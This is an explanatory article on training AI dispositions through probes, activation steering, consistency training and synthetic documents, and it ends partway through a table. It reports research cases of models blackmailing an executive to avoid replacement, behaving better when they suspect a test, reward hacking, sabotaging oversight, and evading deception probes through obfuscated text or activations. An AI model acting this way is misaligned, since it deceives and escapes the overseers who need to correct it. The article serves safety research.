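# Shaping an AI model's dispositions through its internal states, through descriptions of those states, or by editing its activations

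## What dispositions and internal states are, and three ways to train them

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and continues it, one word or fragment of a word at a time. Developers want these models to behave in particular ways, such as telling the truth or refusing to help with a weapon. They mostly shape a model's outputs directly, by showing it good answers to copy or by scoring its answers and training it to give more of the high-scoring ones. Researchers have also developed three less direct methods: training the model on a measurement of its internal state, changing that state while the model runs or trains, and training the model on text that describes the character and inner life developers want it to have.

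All three methods try to shape a disposition, a stable tendency to act in a certain way across situations, including ones that never came up in training. Aristotle's term was *hexis*, which Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, reads as a learned organisation under which some responses come more readily than others. Developers care about dispositions because they can check a model on thousands of prompts before release, but users then bring it millions that nobody checked.

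### One behaviour, two dispositions

Suppose a developer gives two models a programming task, along with the automated tests that will grade it, and the models could pass without doing the work, for instance by editing the test file. Both decline to cheat. One, the honest model, declines because it values honest work, meaning that its refusal depends on whether the work would be genuine. The other, the wary model, declines because it expects someone to check, meaning that its refusal depends on signs that someone will look.

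The two models behave identically on any prompt where a check seems likely, so testing more prompts of that kind won't reveal a difference. Only the honest model still does a job properly when nobody will review it. Aristotle similarly distinguished the virtuous person from the continent one, who does the right thing despite wanting to do otherwise. Zare applies this distinction to AI and concludes that outputs under sampled conditions don't identify the disposition behind them, since a compliant answer may come from a real grasp of the value, a habit triggered by prompts that look like evaluations, or deliberate deception.

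Testing both models with nobody watching helps, but a test is itself a kind of check, so a model whose honesty depends on signs of checking may also respond to signs of testing.

*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a post on the Alignment Forum, considers which motives would lead a model to act in ways that cause training to preserve those motives, and finds several very different answers. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* sorts them into three families. Fitness-seekers pursue reward, or the influence that comes with being the version that training selects. Schemers have other long-term goals and behave as training rewards in order to achieve them. Kludges are combinations of narrower aims that happened to score well. All three would behave alike in training, but in deployment a schemer might try to disable oversight, while a kludge probably wouldn't pursue any novel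 strategy competently. The argument is about what training could select, and doesn't establish which family, if any, fits a given model. The post also acknowledges that the theory omits a model's own reflection, which might matter more than anything else.

In one experiment, models evidently learned to cite reasons that did little to preserve their behaviour under further training. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained copies of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b on three constitutions containing the same five rules. The first gave no reasons, the second said the rules bind the model because its constitution assigns them, and the third derived all the rules from being pro-America. When asked to explain a choice, the second model cited its constitution and the third cited benefits to America. But when the researchers then rewarded the models for answering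 harmful requests disguised as maths problems, all three gave harmful answers at overlapping rates.

### How developers train a model

Training happens in stages. In pretraining, the network predicts the next word across a very large amount of text. After each prediction, an algorithm computes the loss, a number that measures how wrong the prediction was, and adjusts the network's weights (the billions of numbers that determine what it computes) to lower the loss. A pretrained model can continue almost any document in almost any voice, such as a doctor's or a swindler's. Some developers then add a stage called midtraining before they turn the model into an assistant.

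Demonstration fine-tuning applies the same procedure to example conversations in which an assistant behaves as the developer wants. In reinforcement learning, which comes next, the model writes its own answers, a scorer rates them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The scorer can be a set of automated tests for code, but for matters of taste or judgement it is often a reward model, a second network that learns from human ratings. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes the reward model as a stand-in for the human reviewers that takes in a prompt and a response and outputs a single number.

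None of this specifies how the model should arrive at its answer. Fel, Kowal and colleagues call this gap underspecification in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), a paper from the interpretability company Goodfire. If two internal features lower the loss equally well, training doesn't favor either. A model that solves a benchmark problem and a model that passes by reading the unit tests can earn the same reward, and so can the honest model and the wary one.

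### Activations, directions and probes

A network processes text in layers, often several dozen. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each word position, typically thousands long, called the activation. An internal state is what the activations represent at a given moment, such as a belief, an intention or an emotion concept. Using this term does not imply that the model feels anything. As Zare points out, a model can represent fear while attributing it to a character in a story.

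Many concepts correspond, at least roughly, to a direction in the space of activations along which the concept grows stronger or weaker. The simplest way to find a direction is to subtract averages. For example, if a layer's activations contained only two numbers, two flattering responses might produce (5, 2) and (3, 4), and two plain ones (0, −1) and (2, −1). The flattering pair averages (4, 3) and the plain pair (1, −1). Subtracting the plain average from the flattering one gives (3, 4), the direction of flattery in this toy model. Its length is 5 (by Pythagoras), and dividing by that length gives a standard version with length 1, (0.6, 0.8).

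A probe is a small classifier that takes an activation and scores how strongly a concept is present. It usually multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. Here the weights can be 0.6 and 0.8. Before the constant is added, the two averages score 4.8 and −0.2. Their midpoint is 2.3, so a constant of −2.3 makes scores above zero mean "flattering".

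| Response | Activation | Weighted sum | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | (5, 2) | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| Flattering | (3, 4) | 5.0 | 2.7 |
| Plain | (0, −1) | −0.8 | −3.1 |
| Plain | (2, −1) | 0.4 | −1.9 |
| New response | (3, 2) | 3.4 | 1.1 |

The probe classifies the new response as flattering. It would give the same score to an activation of (7, −1), even though that is far from (3, 2). A probe measures position along a single line, so differences at right angles to that line don't change the score.

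The same arithmetic works at full size. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes an automated pipeline that takes a trait and its description, generates prompts to bring out the trait and its opposite, and subtracts the average activations for the opposite from those for the trait. Anthropic calls the resulting direction a persona vector. It extracted persona vectors for evil, sycophancy (insincere flattery) and the tendency to make things up, in two small open models.

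Researchers can also train a probe on labelled examples instead of subtracting averages. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) did this for traits such as appetite for risk, using layer 48 of a Llama model because it performed best on examples kept out of training. The two methods can find different directions. Fel and colleagues explain that training a probe finds the direction that best detects the concept, while the difference of averages estimates how activations change as the concept changes, provided that nothing else changes with it. For example, if all the flattering examples were also longer, the "flattery" direction would partly reflect length.

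A probe can be extremely accurate and still be of little use for predicting what a model will do. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026), three open models ran code through a tool that returned either correct or corrupted results. The models' activations encoded the difference even where the models accepted both, and probes separated the two cases almost perfectly, with scores of 0.997, 0.993 and 1.000, where 0.5 is guessing. Adding the corresponding direction to the activations generally made the models accept fewer of the tool's results, but their answers became only slightly more accurate.

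Fel and colleagues distinguish between expression, which is how much of a concept shows up in the activations or the output, and reliance, which is whether the model's decision depends on that concept. For example, a model that screens résumés may encode an applicant's gender without basing its score on it. Likewise, the honest model and the wary model might both encode "this would be cheating" and "someone will check", but differ in which of those their refusal relies on.

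### Three routes that don't go through outputs alone

The first route scores the internal state and trains on the score: a probe reads the activations while the model produces an answer, and its reading becomes part of the reward or penalty. Fel and colleagues write the combined objective as

L(θ) = R(θ) + λ ω(θ)

where θ stands for the weights, R for the ordinary task loss, ω for how far the internal readings break the developer's rule, and λ for how much that counts. With λ at zero this is ordinary training, and the honest and wary models tie. A suitable ω could separate them.

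A more direct method is to alter the activations by adding or removing a direction, either while the model runs (steering) or while it trains. Lambert's *An Introduction to Character Training* places steering between prompting, which works surprisingly well but isn't stable, and training a character into the weights.

The remaining method is synthetic document training, in which developers continue training the model on machine-written documents that describe its values, character or inner life. Anthropic has used documents about its constitution (a statement of how its model Claude should act and why) and stories about AIs that behave admirably. These texts resemble ordinary pretraining material and contain no sample conversations for the model to imitate.

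Each method can leave the disposition itself unchanged. Training can lower a probe's score by moving the concept to a direction the probe doesn't measure. Steering at run time doesn't change the weights, so its effect stops when the steering stops. A model trained on a description of the disposition may only learn to repeat the description.

### Reward hacking, emergent misalignment and the blackmail test

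Most experiments on these methods look for one of a few failures. One is reward hacking, which means earning the reward in a way the developer didn't intend. Khursheed and colleagues measured it with very simple tasks, such as a thank-you note whose grade depends on how often phrases like "grateful" appear, and with coding tasks whose tests contradict the instructions. No honest solution can pass those tests, so every pass is a hack. The measurement is unambiguous, but it covers only behaviour, and a fitness-seeker and a kludge could produce the same hack.

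Emergent misalignment is the tendency of a model to behave worse in general after training on bad behaviour in one narrow area. Betley and colleagues discovered it by fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code. In OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), the same model, fine-tuned on wrong advice about car maintenance, answered a request for quick ways to make money with "Rob a bank". In the full paper, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found the effect with wrong advice in fields from health to personal finance, and also after reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers. Reward hacking on real coding tasks, however, made their model more deceptive and more prone to sabotage oversight without making it broadly malicious. They traced emergent misalignment largely to a direction they call a "toxic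 persona", and Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found related directions in four open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026).

These models don't always describe themselves accurately, so their self-descriptions are not a reliable guide to their dispositions. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned one model on six narrow kinds of bad data. Some of the resulting models behaved harmfully and reported it, but others behaved harmfully while identifying themselves as aligned AI systems.

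The agentic misalignment test gives a model access to email at a fictional company. The model reads that an executive plans to replace it that afternoon and is having an affair. The scenario closes off the honest ways of objecting, so blackmail looks like the only way to stop the replacement. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* reports results for 16 models from several developers. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 86% of runs when it faced only replacement, and in 96% when it also had a goal that conflicted with the company's plans. No model blackmailed the executive in a control version with neither a threat nor a conflict.

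Anthropic also asked Opus 4 to consider first whether the situation was a test. The model blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs where it said the scenario was real and in 6.5% of those where it said it was being evaluated. A model's stated reasoning may not reflect what drives its choice, so the comparison can't prove that suspicion of a test caused the restraint, but the results are what we would expect from a model that behaves better when it suspects a test.

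Claude models have since improved a great deal on this test. The Next Web (2026) reports that every one released since Claude Haiku 4.5, in October 2025, has scored zero. How much can be inferred from a zero about a model's wider behavior depends on how the developer trained it. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* found that training on prompts very like the test cut blackmail substantially but did not improve the model's results on an alignment assessment that the training hadn't targeted. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, looked for other failures in simulated workplaces and found current models from several developers covertly changing code, helping users commit fraud and mislabelling transcripts.

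## Training on a measurement of the internal state

A developer who has a probe for flattery can train a model to flatter less by putting the probe's score in either the loss or the reward. If the score is in the loss, training computes which changes to the activations would lower it. If it is in the reward, training makes low-scoring responses more likely without computing how the activations produced the score. The choice affects how easily the model can come to score low on the probe while flattering as much as before.

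### A probe in the loss

Training adjusts the weights using a gradient, which lists how much the loss would change if each weight rose slightly. Backpropagation computes the gradient by starting at the loss and working backwards through every operation that contributed to it. When the loss includes a probe's score, as in the objective R(θ) + λω(θ), the probe is one of those operations, so backpropagation also computes how to change the activations to lower the score.

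Suppose again that a layer has only two numbers, and that a flattering response produces the activation (2, 1). The later layers produce flattery in proportion to 0.6 times the first number plus 0.8 times the second, which is 2 here. But the developer trained the probe on imperfect examples, and its weights are (1, 0). Its score therefore depends only on the first number, and is also 2.

| Activation | Probe score | Behaviour score |
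|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0.8 |
| (0, 2.5) | 0 | 2 |

A penalty on the probe score alone would shrink the first number to 0 and leave the second at 1, and the model would flatter less than half as much. But the rest of the training signal may favour flattery, for example because human raters enjoy it, which would raise the second number. At (0, 2.5), the probe score is zero but the model flatters exactly as much as it did at the start.

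The behaviour doesn't change because the move from (2, 1) to (0, 2.5) is at right angles to (0.6, 0.8). In this toy model, training can lower the probe's score without changing the behaviour whenever the probe's direction differs from the one the behaviour depends on. If the probe's weights were (0.6, 0.8), any fall in its score would be a fall in flattery. A real layer has thousands of numbers, which gives training many more ways to lower the score without reducing flattery.

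Goodfire, a company that wants to use interpretability in training, acknowledges in *Intentionally designing the future of AI* that naive training through a probe makes the probe less effective and leaves the behaviour in place. It describes the same failure in a related method that deletes a concept's direction from each weight update. For example, training on maths answers written in pirate-speak teaches a model both maths and pirate-speak. Deleting the pirate directions from the gradient doesn't stop the model from learning pirate-speak, because talking like a pirate still lowers the training loss and the model learns to represent it another way. Goodfire concludes that developers should avoid "fighting backprop" and look for methods that make the wanted behaviour the easiest for training to find.

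### A probe in the reward

For reinforcement learning, write π(y) for the probability that a model with weights θ gives the response y, g(y) for the grade on the task and s(y) for the probe's score. If the developer subtracts the score from the grade, the reward is r(y) = g(y) − λs(y), and training tries to raise its average over all possible responses:

J(θ) = Σ π(y) r(y)

The weights affect this average in two ways. They determine how likely each response is, and if the probe reads the model that is being trained, they also determine the activations and therefore the score. The product rule gives a term for each, with ∇ standing for the gradient with respect to θ:

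∇J = Σ r(y) ∇π(y) + Σ π(y) ∇r(y)

Two substitutions make this easier to use. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so ∇π(y) = π(y) ∇log π(y). And the task grade of a given response doesn't depend on the weights, so ∇r(y) = −λ∇s(y). Writing E for the average over responses that the model produces,

∇J = E[r(y) ∇log π(y)] − λ E[∇s(y)]

Policy gradient methods, the usual algorithms for reinforcement learning on language models, estimate only E[r(y) ∇log π(y)]. They sample responses, compute the gradient of each one's log-probability and multiply it by the reward, which includes the probe's score. They don't differentiate the score itself, so they omit the term −λE[∇s(y)], which would train the model to write the same response with activations that score lower.

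For example, suppose a model cheats on a programming task with probability 0.8 and works honestly otherwise, and that both responses get a task grade of 1. The probe scores cheating at 0.9 and honest work at 0.1. With λ = 1, cheating earns 0.1 and honest work earns 0.9. If a single weight controls the choice through the standard logistic curve, the log-probability gradients are 0.2 for cheating and −0.8 for honesty, and the policy gradient is

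0.8 × 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.9 × (−0.8) = −0.128

The negative sign means training lowers the weight, which makes cheating less likely. The sum does not depend on how the activations that produce either response might change.

If the probe reads the live model, though, the score of a given response can still shift during training, because updates that change what the model writes also change its activations. Scoring with a frozen copy prevents this. The model in training writes the response, a copy with the original weights processes it, and the probe reads the copy's activations. The score then depends on the text and the original weights but not on θ, so ∇s(y) is exactly zero and the policy gradient loses nothing by omitting it. Training can therefore raise the score only by changing what the model writes.

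The model could still produce a dishonest text that the probe misjudges, and later experiments tested this. Another limitation is that a hidden motive can't show up in the frozen copy's activations if it leaves no trace in the text. If the honest model and the wary model decline to cheat in the same words, the copy processes the same text and both models get the same score. So this design suits failures that a reader with the right knowledge could find in the text, such as false statements.

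### Rewarding a model for correcting its own false claims

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire (2026) applied the design to hallucinations, the false claims that language models state as fact. Checking a long answer for these takes a lot of work, because someone has to look up dozens of names, dates and figures. The researchers did the checking once, trained probes to predict the results, and then used the probes as the scorer in reinforcement learning.

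Google's open model Gemma 3 12B answered about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, extracted almost five million checkable claims from the answers and looked them up on the web. It found support for 65%, marked 23% as unsupported, and had too little information to judge the rest. Gemma then wrote corrections and retractions for the unsupported claims, and Gemini graded them. Only 15% of the corrections fixed the error without adding a new one, although 69% of the retractions withdrew the right claim.

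These labels trained four probes on Gemma's activations. They are more elaborate than a single weighted sum, because each can combine activations from many word positions:

- The localisation probe finds the stretches of text that make a checkable claim.
- The classification probe estimates whether a claim is false. It scored 0.94 on examples kept out of training, where 0.5 is guessing.
- The correction probe estimates whether a proposed correction fixes the error.
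- The retraction probe estimates whether a retraction withdraws the right claim.

During training, the model answers a question and the first two probes search the answer for claims with a score of at least 0.7. For each claim, the model receives a prompt in which a grader has flagged it in a student's work. The model then writes a short continuation that maintains, corrects or retracts the claim. The correction or retraction probe scores the continuation from the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma.

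A probe trained to recognise good corrections isn't trained to penalise garbled prose, so the researchers added checks for legibility and substance. The frozen Gemma makes these judgements in words. An illegible or badly formatted continuation receives −0.2. One that is too vague, mentions the imaginary student or grader, or doesn't match the chosen action receives 0. The rest receive a probe score, which the researchers limited to between 0.1 and 0.95.

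Retracting is easier than correcting, so a model could collect rewards by retracting everything. To discourage this, the researchers multiplied the score for retractions by 0.65 and subtracted an adjustable penalty, which rises whenever retractions exceed 40% of the total. With the penalty at zero, a retraction that the probe scores at 0.9 earns 0.585, while a correction with the same score earns 0.9. If the correction fails a stricter specificity test, its reward can't exceed 0.65.

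After 360 training steps, hallucinations had fallen by 58% with the model and the probes working together. The probes monitor each answer as the model writes it. When they flag a claim, the model writes 32 possible repairs, a vote among them selects the action, and the reward probes choose the best version. That repair goes into the answer, and the model continues from there.

| Setup | Unsupported claims per answer |
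|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 |
| Trained model on its own | 15.8 |
| Trained model with repairs inserted as it writes | 9.6 |
| The same, after crediting successful repairs and charging for true claims it altered | 7.4 |

Training the model accounts for 10 of the 58 percentage points. Another 35 come from the rest of the answer becoming more careful once repairs are inserted, and 13 come from the repairs themselves. Inserting repairs reduces errors by about a quarter even with the untrained model, according to Goodfire's companion article, *Features as Rewards*. The 10 points from training are the best evidence of a changed disposition, because they remain when nobody runs the probes. The trained model made about as many checkable claims per answer as the original (63.4 against 63.6), so the improvement didn't come from saying less. Scores on standard benchmarks also stayed about the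 same. The largest fall was two points, on a test of general knowledge.

After training, the model almost never stood by a true claim that the probes had wrongly flagged, which is presumably not what the researchers wanted. The original model stood by such claims in roughly 29% to 44% of cases, depending on the run. The reward scheme gives credit for corrections and retractions but not for maintaining a claim, so a model that gives way whenever it is challenged does well. These false alarms occurred only about once per answer, and the 58% already accounts for them. Still, a tendency to back down from true statements is close to sycophancy, and the probes didn't measure it.

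The probes still worked after training. They caught 62% of unsupported claims on the original model and 61% on the trained model when reading its own activations. The correction and retraction probes, which training had optimised against, chose equally good repairs whether they read the frozen copy or the trained model. Goodfire takes this as evidence that changing the behaviour was easier than changing the representations, but calls it "only a first data point". Prasad and colleagues accept that more training might change the result. Their evaluation relies on the same Gemini system that labelled the probes' training data, so any blind spot in that system would affect both.

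Goodfire's article suggests three possible reasons why a model could contain the information needed to correct itself and not use it. The model may be unsure whether the task calls for facts or invention, earlier training may have rewarded fluent confidence, or the parts of the network that check facts may have little influence on the output. One comparison supports the idea that the model contains information it doesn't use. For each false claim, the researchers took 256 repairs by the untrained Gemma and selected one, either with the probes or by asking Gemma to rate them from 1 to 10. The probes' choices were right almost 15 percentage points more often. Scoring the first 300 steps with the probes cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for having Gemini check everything.

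### Matching the activations of a clean prompt

A developer can also train on internal states without a probe, by using the model's own activations from a case where it behaves better as the target. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) uses pairs of prompts. The clean prompt asks a question plainly. The wrapped prompt asks the same question with a manipulative addition, such as the user's preference for a wrong answer, or a role-play that disguises a harmful request (a jailbreak). Activation consistency training teaches the model to produce activations on the wrapped prompt that match its activations on the clean one.

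The researchers first checked whether this would help. They ran a small model, Gemma 2 2B, on multiple-choice questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, and overwrote its activations on the prompt with those from the same prompt without the suggestion. The model resisted the suggestion 86% of the time, up from 49%. Overwriting a single layer raised the figure only to 65%, which suggested that training should cover every layer.

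The loss builds the same substitution into the weights. Let h(θ, t, l, p) be the activation at word position t and layer l when a model with weights θ reads prompt p, and let θ₀ be the weights before training. Then

ℓ(θ) = average over t and l of ‖h(θ, t, l, wrapped) − sg[h(θ₀, t, l, clean)]‖²

The double bars mean the length of the difference, and sg, for "stop-gradient", means that the algorithm treats the clean activation as a constant. Without it, training could also lower the loss by changing the clean activation.

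This puts the measurement back in the loss, with gradients flowing through the activations, but the trick from the toy example no longer works. Suppose the clean prompt produces the activation (0, 1) and the wrapped prompt produces (2, 1), so the squared distance between them is 4. Moving the wrapped activation to (0, 2.5) would satisfy a probe that reads only the first number, but the squared distance would still be 2.25. The loss reaches zero only when the wrapped activation is (0, 1), where the behaviour has changed as well.

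The constraint still has gaps. Training was unstable when the researchers applied the loss at every position, so they restricted it to the words at the end that both prompts share. The loss also doesn't cover the response, so the model can still draw on the manipulative text while it writes its answer.

Irpan and colleagues compared this with output-level consistency training, a simpler method that ignores internal states. It records the model's answer to the clean prompt and fine-tunes the model to give that answer to the wrapped one. In the table, "resists" is the percentage of questions on which the model didn't choose the user's wrong answer, and "jailbroken" is the percentage of disguised harmful requests from the ClearHarm test set that succeeded.

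| Model | Resists: before | Resists: activations | Resists: outputs | Jailbroken: before | Jailbroken: activations | Jailbroken: outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 64.0 | 61.7 | 54.4 | 16.9 | 2.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 82.4 | 80.0 | 71.3 | 13.5 | 3.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 73.3 | 74.0 | 88.8 | 72.4 | 33.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 80.1 | 79.5 | 76.4 | 56.3 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 86.7 | 89.2 | 67.8 | 52.2 | 2.9 |

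Training on activations and training on outputs work about equally well against sycophancy, but training on outputs works far better against jailbreaks. Training on activations had milder side effects. Gemini 2.5 Flash originally answered 98% of harmless requests that merely look like jailbreaks. It still answered 95% after training on activations, but only 73% after training on outputs. The researchers write that they had wrongly expected training on activations either to be too hard or to work much better than training on outputs.

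Both methods reduced sycophancy in Gemma 3 4B, but they changed its activations differently. Training on outputs moved the activations for clean and wrapped prompts further apart, even as the answers converged. Training on activations brought those activations closer together but hardly made the model more likely to reproduce its clean answers word for word.

### When the clean state is itself the problem

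The consistency loss reaches zero when the two activations match, whatever the clean one represents. If a model already flatters on clean prompts, the training teaches it to flatter on other prompts too. Irpan and colleagues warned of this and trained their jailbreak defence only on requests that the model refused in undisguised form.

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, UK AI Security Institute, 2026) tested what happens without such a starting point. The researchers fine-tuned open models to have specific faults, then applied seven kinds of consistency training. Activation consistency training cut reward hacking in all 20 runs, by an average of 55.2 percentage points, and cut emergent misalignment by 17.2 points. But it increased sycophancy by 18.8 points, and sycophancy fell in only 2 of the 20 runs. The output-level method had similar effects, cutting reward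 hacking by 48.5 points and emergent misalignment by 17.5 while increasing sycophancy by 10.0.

The paper attributes the conflict with the earlier sycophancy results to the starting models. Irpan and colleagues used ordinary assistants that mostly answer clean prompts well, whereas these models were already sycophantic. The increase also occurred mainly in models without the usual assistant training. Across consistency methods, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in the base versions of Llama 3.1 but changed by only −0.2 points in the versions Meta had tuned to follow instructions. Applying the method to a finished assistant therefore carries less risk of increasing sycophancy than applying it earlier.

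Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training weakens faults that vary from one prompt to the next and strengthens those that are stable. Their reward-hacking models exploited tasks in many unrelated ways, while their sycophantic models followed a fixed pattern of agreement and praise. A small and a large model's answers to the same prompts differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. That fits the explanation but doesn't establish it, and fine-tuning models on their own answers, without any consistency requirement, also reduced reward hacking, by 7.1 points. Africa and Mani didn't test scheming, which they expect to be a stable fault. If both their explanation and that expectation are right, consistency training could make a scheming model scheme more consistently.

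### Unlearning that hides knowledge

Unlearning methods try to remove particular knowledge from a model, such as how to carry out cyberattacks, without retraining it from scratch. Some train only on the model's outputs, while others train on its internal states, for instance by pushing its activations on the unwanted subject towards a random direction. Developers usually judge both kinds by the model's answers, so they may not be able to tell whether the model has lost the knowledge or still has it but no longer expresses it.

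Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined publicly available models that had undergone unlearning on cybersecurity and found that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the hazardous knowledge rather than remove it. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (2026), in *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活*, reports that 14 of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

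Internal measurements might eventually provide a better check of whether unlearning has removed knowledge. *The Geometry of Ignorance* (Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's activations on questions about a subject with its activations on the same questions without the identifying names. The differences point in similar directions when the model knows the subject and in scattered directions when it doesn't. This distinguished Harry Potter from invented authors in all ten models tested. After unlearning, the same measurements were related to how easily the knowledge could be recovered, but the direction of that relationship depended on the recovery method, so a single measurement can't yet show that the knowledge is gone.

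## What happens to a detector once a model is trained on it

Suppose a developer penalises a model whenever a probe for deception gives its answer a high score, and the scores fall during training. The model may have become honest. It may instead still deceive people, but with text that doesn't trigger the probe. *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque et al., 2026) calls this an obfuscated policy, where a policy is a model's way of responding. Or the text may be as deceptive as before, but the model's activations now encode the deception in a way the probe doesn't detect. The paper calls these obfuscated activations.

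Researchers can tell these outcomes apart by running the probe on the trained model's activations for each answer, then on the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it reads the same text.

| Outcome | Answers | Probe on the original model | Probe on the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Honest | Low | Low |
| Changed text | Deceptive | Low | Low |
| Changed encoding | Deceptive | High | Low |

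The two readings differ only if the encoding has changed. Both scores are low for an honest model and for a model whose lies the probe misreads as honest, so telling these models apart requires evidence from outside the probe, such as hidden tests of the code.

### How often training produces honesty

Taufeeque and colleagues studied programming exercises in which the model can see the test that will grade it, and can either write a function that solves the problem or hardcode the expected answer. A penalty on long answers meant that hardcoding earned the highest reward. The researchers trained four models on these exercises with reinforcement learning, subtracted a penalty based on a deception probe from the reward, and varied the size of that penalty and of the KL penalty.

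The KL penalty (for Kullback–Leibler) charges a model for moving away from its starting point. If π(y) is the probability that the trained model gives the response y, and π₀(y) is the original model's probability, the divergence between them is

D = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y))

and training maximises the average reward minus βD, where β sets the strength of the penalty. D is zero when the two models behave identically. It becomes large when the trained model often gives responses that the original almost never gave. For a model that could adopt any probabilities at all, the best choice makes π(y) proportional to π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β), where r(y) is the reward. The odds of cheating are then

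odds of cheating = original odds × exp((reward for cheating − reward for honest work)/β)

Suppose the original model cheats 1% of the time, and the probe would miss 1% of those cheats. Honest work receives an average reward of 0.5, because some attempts fail. Cheating receives a reward of 1 if the probe misses it and 0 if the probe flags it.

| β | Cheating without the detector | Cheating with the detector |
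|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 99.6% | 69% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 1.5% |
| 0.2 | 11% | 0.2% |

The detector removes the reward for ordinary cheating but not for cheating it misses, which the original model produced once in 10,000 answers. A strong KL penalty keeps this undetected cheating rare, but under a weak penalty it becomes dominant. Cheating also increases if harder problems lower the reward for honest work. With a KL coefficient of β = 0.1, it rises from 1.5% to 23% when that reward falls from 0.5 to 0.2.

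Real training won't match these percentages, but Taufeeque and colleagues found the same pattern. Raising either penalty made honest models more likely. When both were high enough, the honest models passed all the tests as often as models that had never had an incentive to cheat, and this held for all four. When the penalties were too weak, the models learned to write deceptive text that the probe missed, and by the end of training that text often scored lower than honest answers. So a developer who picks the model with the lowest probe score could end up with a deceptive one.

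The probe penalty did not make the encoding change more than it would have changed anyway, as the derivation for policy gradients predicts.

### Representation drift

Researchers usually report a probe's accuracy as its AUC (area under the curve), the chance that it scores a randomly chosen deceptive answer above a randomly chosen honest one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. If two deceptive answers score 0.9 and 0.4, and two honest ones score 0.5 and 0.1, the probe ranks three of the four possible pairs correctly, so its AUC is 0.75. Halving all four scores would leave the AUC at 0.75, but an alarm with a threshold of 0.7 would then miss both deceptive answers instead of one.

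In Taufeeque and colleagues' experiments, general deception probes trained on material unrelated to the programming task started with an AUC of about 0.99. After ordinary reinforcement learning with no detector penalty, their AUC fell to between 0.38 and 0.66. The researchers call this representation drift: training changed how the models encoded their own cheating. Retraining the general probes on the finished models didn't solve the problem. A new probe trained on the programming task itself reached 1.00, so the models still encoded the difference between hardcoding and honest work, but not along the general deception direction.

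One explanation is that the models had come to treat hardcoding as honest. The share of responses that called it acceptable rose from 10–40% before training to 45–65% afterwards. If so, the probe may be reading the models correctly, because they cheat with less of the internal state it measures. A developer who relied on the probe would then miss a disposition that had become worse.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports an average of 0.376 across the four models, with wide variation between results (standard deviation 0.261). It also gives a less alarming explanation for scores below 0.5. If a probe is trained only on yes-or-no questions that the model answers truthfully, the true answer is always the one the context calls for, and the probe may learn to track either. When the context calls for a lie, the two answers are opposite, so a probe that tracks the required answer produces reversed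 rankings even if the model still encodes the truth. Probes trained on both truthful and deceptive cases reached 1.00 in settings where probes trained only on truthful cases scored near zero.

Drift breaks some probes but not others. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), the performance of probes fitted to a model during training fell to near chance within 1,500 further steps. But in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes kept working after distillation, in which a small model learns from reasoning written by a stronger one, even though the internal representations had rotated. Developers can't tell from the size of the internal change whether an old probe still works, so they have to test it on the new model.

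Findings also conflict directly on whether a probe penalty adds to drift. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on programming problems with a loophole. They ran each setup ten times, with the data in a different order each time. In the runs with a probe penalty, the model first learned hacks that the probe had misclassified from the start. The model's encoding shifted later, once hacking was already dominant. On a scale from 0 to 1, the probe's final score for the same text was 0.24 lower on the trained model than on the original.

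The researchers also tried screening, which discards flagged answers instead of penalising them. In some of those runs the model still learned to hack, but the encoding didn't shift. This is fairly good evidence that the penalty contributed to the shift in the penalised runs. That needn't contradict the derivation, which rules out only a direct push to write the same answer with different activations. The probe read the current model's activations, so answers whose activations happened to score low earned more reward, and training could have favoured them step after step.

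### Whether a new probe recovers what the old one lost

If a concept has only moved, a developer can train a new probe to find it. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, tested this on Gemma 3 1B, a small model without safety training, by having it reply to toxic online comments. In one method, the model wrote five replies to each comment, a probe identified the least and most toxic, and preference training taught the model to favour the least toxic. A comparison run used an ordinary text classifier instead of the probe. In the other method, the researchers fine-tuned the model on toxic comments and added the probe's score to the loss.

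They then tested three kinds of probe on the finished models: those used in training, those held out from training, and new ones trained from scratch.

| Training | Toxic replies | Training probes (AUC) | Held-out probes | New probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences, text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| Preferences, one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
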